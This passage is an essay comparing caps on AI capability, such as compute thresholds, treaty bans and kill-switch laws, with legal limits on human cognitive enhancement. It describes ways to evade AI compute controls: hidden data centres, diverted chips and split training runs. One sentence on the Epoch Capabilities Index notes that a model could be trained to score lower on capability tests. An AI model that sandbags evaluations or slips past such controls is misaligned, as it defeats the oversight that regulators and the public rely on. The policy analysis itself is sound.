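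Douglas concludes that a good case for banning an enhancement everywhere provides at least some case for banning it in sport, where fairness is a further concern. The reverse inference is weaker, because a good case for banning it in sport may depend on fairness alone and so lend no support to a ban elsewhere. Similarly, if an AI model is too dangerous for anyone to use, that is a reason to keep it out of chess tournaments, but its potential to ruin a tournament is no reason to keep it out of hospitals.

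## Compute thresholds and limits on enhancement: setting and enforcing the line

Sports officials can enforce doping rules because athletes agree to give blood and urine on request. A government that wants to cap AI or restrict cognitive enhancement has no such agreement, so it has to choose a measurable limit and then find the people who exceed it. Many people think this is easier with AI, and count that as a relevant difference between the two cases.

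A good reason to limit very capable minds remains good even if offenders are hard to catch, just as poisoning is still wrong when it leaves no trace. But a rule that many people evade does little good, and it puts those who obey at a disadvantage, like the job applicant who stays unenhanced while nine rivals cheat. Enforcement that works can also wrong people. The police could probably enforce a total ban on stimulants by drawing everyone's blood each week, but nobody should want them to. The intrusion that detection requires is therefore a moral difference between capping AI and restricting human enhancement, while ease of detection is a practical difference that a new invention could remove.

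### Why regulators count computation

People can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, which makes all three hard to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is a better point of intervention for four reasons:

- Outsiders can detect it, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.
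- Suppliers can exclude people from it, because a chip is a physical object that they can refuse to sell.
- Regulators can quantify it by counting chips and operations.
- Only a few companies can produce it.

The last of these still held in 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

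Cognitive enhancement lacks most of these advantages. A clinic that selects embryos for intelligence looks like any other fertility clinic. A supplier could refuse to sell it a DNA sequencer, but hospitals need the same machines to diagnose disease. Enhancement has no unit as clear as the FLOP. A regulator could limit the expected gain to, say, five IQ points, but the estimate would depend on which genetic score the clinic used, and the child might end up 15 points above or below it. Thousands of clinics around the world offer IVF, and far more doctors can prescribe a stimulant.

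FLOP are also only a proxy for what people worry about. Sastry and colleagues warned that algorithms would improve, that some small specialised models might be dangerous, and that companies would have reasons to hide or divert chips. They recommended exempting small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy.

### Where governments and campaigners put the line

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, but may argue that it doesn't pose such a risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers of models above that threshold must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents. Those developers with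 annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

Neither law imposes a cap, so a company may train a model of any size if it carries out these duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws concerning transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's legislature came closer to a cap in 2024, when it passed SB 1047. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have prohibited releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because a rule aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller dangerous ones.

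Bans on training above a compute threshold exist only in proposals. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would require monitoring of training above one threshold and prohibit it above a higher one. It would also limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, since a company could otherwise keep improving an old model. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would require licences above one compute level and prohibit training above a much higher one. He also wants to limit any one system to 10^20 FLOP per second, about what 100,000 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) can do at full speed.

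| Rule or proposal | Training compute | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Extra safety duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident reports |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | Ban |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | Licence |
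| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Ban |

The compute limits in the proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000, mainly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues therefore choose a low limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much compute as they would allow. Aguirre's higher limit would preserve more of AI's benefits but is more likely to be too high.

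### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose a model that can help people make biological weapons takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train today. If the trend continues, training a model with the same capability will take about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in one year and 2 × 10^25 FLOP in two.

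| Years from now | Compute needed | Thresholds it still exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^26 | SB 53, EU AI Act, MIRI's ban |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10^25 | EU AI Act, MIRI's ban |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^25 | EU AI Act, MIRI's ban |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10^24 | MIRI's ban |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^24 | MIRI's ban |
| 5 | 8.2 × 10^23 | None of these |

A legislature could keep up with algorithmic progress by cutting the threshold by two thirds every year, but more people each year would be able to afford a forbidden training run. MIRI's treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000. Running at half their top speed, they would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations, slow enough to discourage most violators. But they could perform 2.5 × 10^23 operations in one year, and after about six years of algorithmic progress that would be enough to train the weapons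 model.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own, by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. They call their treaty's restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but the alternative might eventually be monitoring home computers, which they think would be wrong even if it worked.

Limits on enhancement would erode too. A law that let parents choose among no more than five embryos would allow larger gains as genetic scores improved. But even with a perfect score, the best of five embryos would be at most about 12 IQ points above the average one. Nobody knows of a similar ceiling on the capability developers can get from 10^24 FLOP.

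### A cap pegged to human performance

A regulator could compare AI with people instead of counting operations. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposed restricting an AI's computing power, memory and speed so that it could do no more than a human, and perhaps giving it some human biases. The paper cites an estimate that the brain performs at most about 10^17 operations per second. Roughly 100 H100s can match that. The proposal would also limit the AI to 10 gigabytes of storage, so that it couldn't hold a copy of Wikipedia. Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that an AI with human speed could still think much better than any human, so limits on hardware wouldn't be enough.

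A limit on performance addresses the worry more directly, but a limit defined by human performance would rise with enhancement. Suppose no AI may outscore the top one in 1,000 people on a set of reasoning tests, a threshold equivalent to an IQ of about 146. If everyone gained 30 points, the same rule would let AI reach the level of a person with an IQ of about 176 today. If the rule instead referred to the best living human, a company could raise the cap for the whole industry by paying to enhance one exceptionally gifted person.

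Whether the cap should rise depends on its purpose. If it is meant to keep AI from outrunning its overseers, it could reasonably rise once the overseers themselves were more capable and the public had grounds to trust them. OpenAI's proposal to let limits on AI move with human capabilities makes most sense if this is the purpose. If the cap is meant to stop a model from helping a terrorist make a virus, smarter humans are a reason to raise it only if they have also built better defences, because higher intelligence alone would not make the virus less deadly.

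### Proposals to slow AI in 2026

The American bills of 2026 rely less on a fixed amount of compute and more on officials' judgement. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the standards body CAISI limit how fast capabilities or inputs grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use the oversight requirement to effectively ban fully automated AI research.

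A limit on AI capabilities requires an agreed scale. CAISI could, for example, limit each company to a gain of seven points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, half the recent rate. But a company could train a model to do worse on the tests used in the index, and an average over many tests could hide a sudden improvement in hacking. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act might help with measurement. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct CAISI to track AI systems that research and develop later ones.

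Inputs are easier to count, but limiting them may achieve less than expected. Epoch AI estimated in 2024, in work that Scher and colleagues cite, that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, that is like multiplying compute by about 13 each year. If CAISI froze training compute, developers would still get the threefold gain, so they would need about 2.4 years to make the progress that now takes one. It might take longer, since the experiments that lead to better algorithms also use compute.

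Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time developers could need about a fifth as much compute for the same capability. But the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office describes this as a targeted power over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and presents the bill as a minimum that states may exceed (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

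Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which independent organisations check a model before its release. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Under its July version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Neither approach depends on choosing the right threshold years in advance. But emergency powers help only if officials notice the danger in time, and licensing at release does not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

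Amodei's November plan would fill some of that gap, since its waiting period applies to a company's own use of a new model in AI research. The plan would also let the government block risky training. Anthropic's voluntary delays are a smaller step. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated that the six-week postponement of Anthropic's next training run would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the postponement, and its rivals haven't agreed to wait.

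### Laws on human enhancement

No country has a law that limits how intelligent a person may be. Governments instead restrict particular enhancement methods, usually because of safety or addiction, and they restrict some much more strictly than others.

Heritable editing faces the tightest rules. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries in 2020 that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few with exceptions, and found none that expressly allowed it. China sent He Jiankui to prison for three years and later made starting such a pregnancy a specific crime. The United States has no criminal ban, but since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start such pregnancies. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, which about 30 countries have ratified, comes closest to a ban on genetic enhancement as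 such. It allows people to modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and never with the aim of changing descendants.

In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable gene editing. They objected mainly that the technique was unsafe and lacked a good medical justification. These objections could stop applying, as could the case for delaying AI until safety research catches up. Someone who thinks parents should never design a child's mind would want a permanent ban.

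Some countries regulate embryo selection much less strictly than embryo editing. American companies, including Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, began selling predictions of embryos' IQ in 2025, and no federal law stops parents from using them. An American couple can therefore legally seek three extra IQ points by choosing among their embryos, but no American clinic can legally offer to edit one for the same gain. The main justification for the difference is that an edit could introduce a harmful change that neither parent carried. Britain restricts selection more tightly, and its clinics may test embryos only for approved medical conditions.

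Drug laws are odder limits on enhancement. In Britain, someone who has Ritalin without a prescription can in principle go to prison for up to five years. Possessing modafinil isn't a crime, though selling it without authorisation is. The difference is due to Ritalin's greater risk of abuse and has little to do with which drug makes people cleverer.

Implants fall under the rules for medical devices, so a company has to show that the benefits justify the risks for a stated use. That is much harder when the brain surgery is for a healthy person than for someone who is paralysed. The EU also regulates brain stimulators worn outside the head, even when the maker claims no medical purpose, and in 2022 it put them in its highest risk class. UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology, which isn't legally binding, advises against using the technology on children for anything but therapy and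 warns employers against using it to monitor productivity. It leaves adults considerable freedom to use the technology to improve their memory.

These laws are stricter than the AI thresholds but also narrower. A clinic that edits an embryo for a two-point IQ gain breaks the law in dozens of countries, while a company that makes its model far more capable usually only has to file reports. But the laws restrict particular methods of enhancement, so few of them would apply if parents could raise a child's IQ by 30 points with a vitamin.

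### Detecting a hidden data centre or an enhanced person

An inspector looking for secret AI training can start with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think many of the rest are traceable too, but around a million would still be unaccounted for. If a tenth of those were in one secret data centre and each matched an H100, they could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about six hours, running at half their peak speed.

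A site that size would be hard to conceal, though Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule it out. Even a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can usually pick out its cooling equipment. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit with their equipment in a 12-metre shipping container. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous model also falls threefold a year, it would drop from 10,000 to 100 in a little over four years. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

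Evidence of enhancement depends heavily on the method.

| What an inspector looks for | Where the evidence is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulant | Blood or urine | Usually a few days |
| Brain implant | A scan | As long as the implant is in place |
| Many genetic edits | A comparison of the child's DNA with both parents' | For life |
| Embryo selection | Records at the clinic or testing company | As long as someone keeps them |
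| Large AI training run | Chip sales, power use and cooling equipment | As long as the site exists |
| Small AI training run | Mostly informants and records | Varies |

Children normally have around 70 mutations that neither parent carries, scattered across the genome, so hundreds of changes at places linked to intelligence would stand out. Embryo selection leaves no such trace, because the same child could have been born by chance.

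A government can check for enhancement by inspecting clinics, which Britain already does, instead of testing children. Testing children would be far more intrusive than putting cameras in a data centre, but inspecting clinics intrudes on children no more than inspecting a chip factory does. Drugs are harder to control at the source, since anyone can order pills by post.

Enforcing limits on AI also intrudes on people. Scher and colleagues would have governments police the research ban by interviewing researchers and gathering intelligence on them, which they expect to affect thousands or tens of thousands of people. A scientist might reasonably find having to account for her ideas to an inspector worse than a clinic inspection. So a compute limit has a moral advantage over restrictions on enhancement only while it can be confined to large data centres.

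### Evasion

The main weakness of national limits on enhancement is that people can get around them abroad. The New York fertility doctor John Zhang went to Mexico to carry out a procedure that American rules didn't allow, and in 2016 a boy was born with mitochondrial DNA from a third person. Embryo selection may not require travel. The Guardian reported in 2025 that some British patients were obtaining their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company that ranked the embryos by predicted IQ.

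AI chips cross borders too. Hashim and colleagues describe December 2026 hearings where members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he hadn't known. A company could also rent chips in a country outside the agreement, or spread its training over many small clusters, although slow connections between them make this inefficient.

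Evading a limit on AI could do far more damage than evading a limit on embryo selection. A ban on selecting embryos for intelligence still prevents nine tenths of the selection if one couple in ten ignores it, and each evasion produces a child with perhaps three extra IQ points. But if one AI company in ten ignores a ban on superintelligence, the ban may have prevented nothing, because a single system could endanger everyone and the company could copy it. Although an AI limit is easier to enforce, its enforcers can therefore tolerate far fewer failures. Enforcers of a ban on genetic enhancement would face the same problem if the enhancement were so strong that one enhanced person could cause a catastrophe.

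### Undoing a mistake

Officials may be able to reverse an approval they should not have given. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned less than three weeks later, on 1 July. The Institute for Law & AI criticised the government for improvising with powers not designed for frontier AI and for giving the company no due process. Still, the controls did take the models out of use, and restoring them was just as simple.

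The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the technical means to quickly throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Some human enhancements are reversible too, since a stimulant wears off and a surgeon can sometimes remove an implant, but nobody can undo the effects of a genome edit that shaped a brain from before birth. Someone who inherits one copy of an edited gene will also pass it on to about half of their children.

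A company can no longer recall a model once it publishes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) or a thief steals them. Limits on training would then come too late for that model. Scher and colleagues point out that governments would have to control who could run it, which takes much more invasive measures. In one respect a public model is harder to undo than a genetic edit, because strangers can copy it a million times in a day, while the edit spreads only as fast as people have children. But a government is at least allowed to delete every copy of the model it finds.

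Reversibility therefore favours closed models over open ones and pills over edited embryos, rather than AI in general. A cautious government could let a company offer a new model through its own servers after moderate testing, but demand much stronger evidence before anyone published the weights. That stronger standard would be closer to the one it set for editing embryos.
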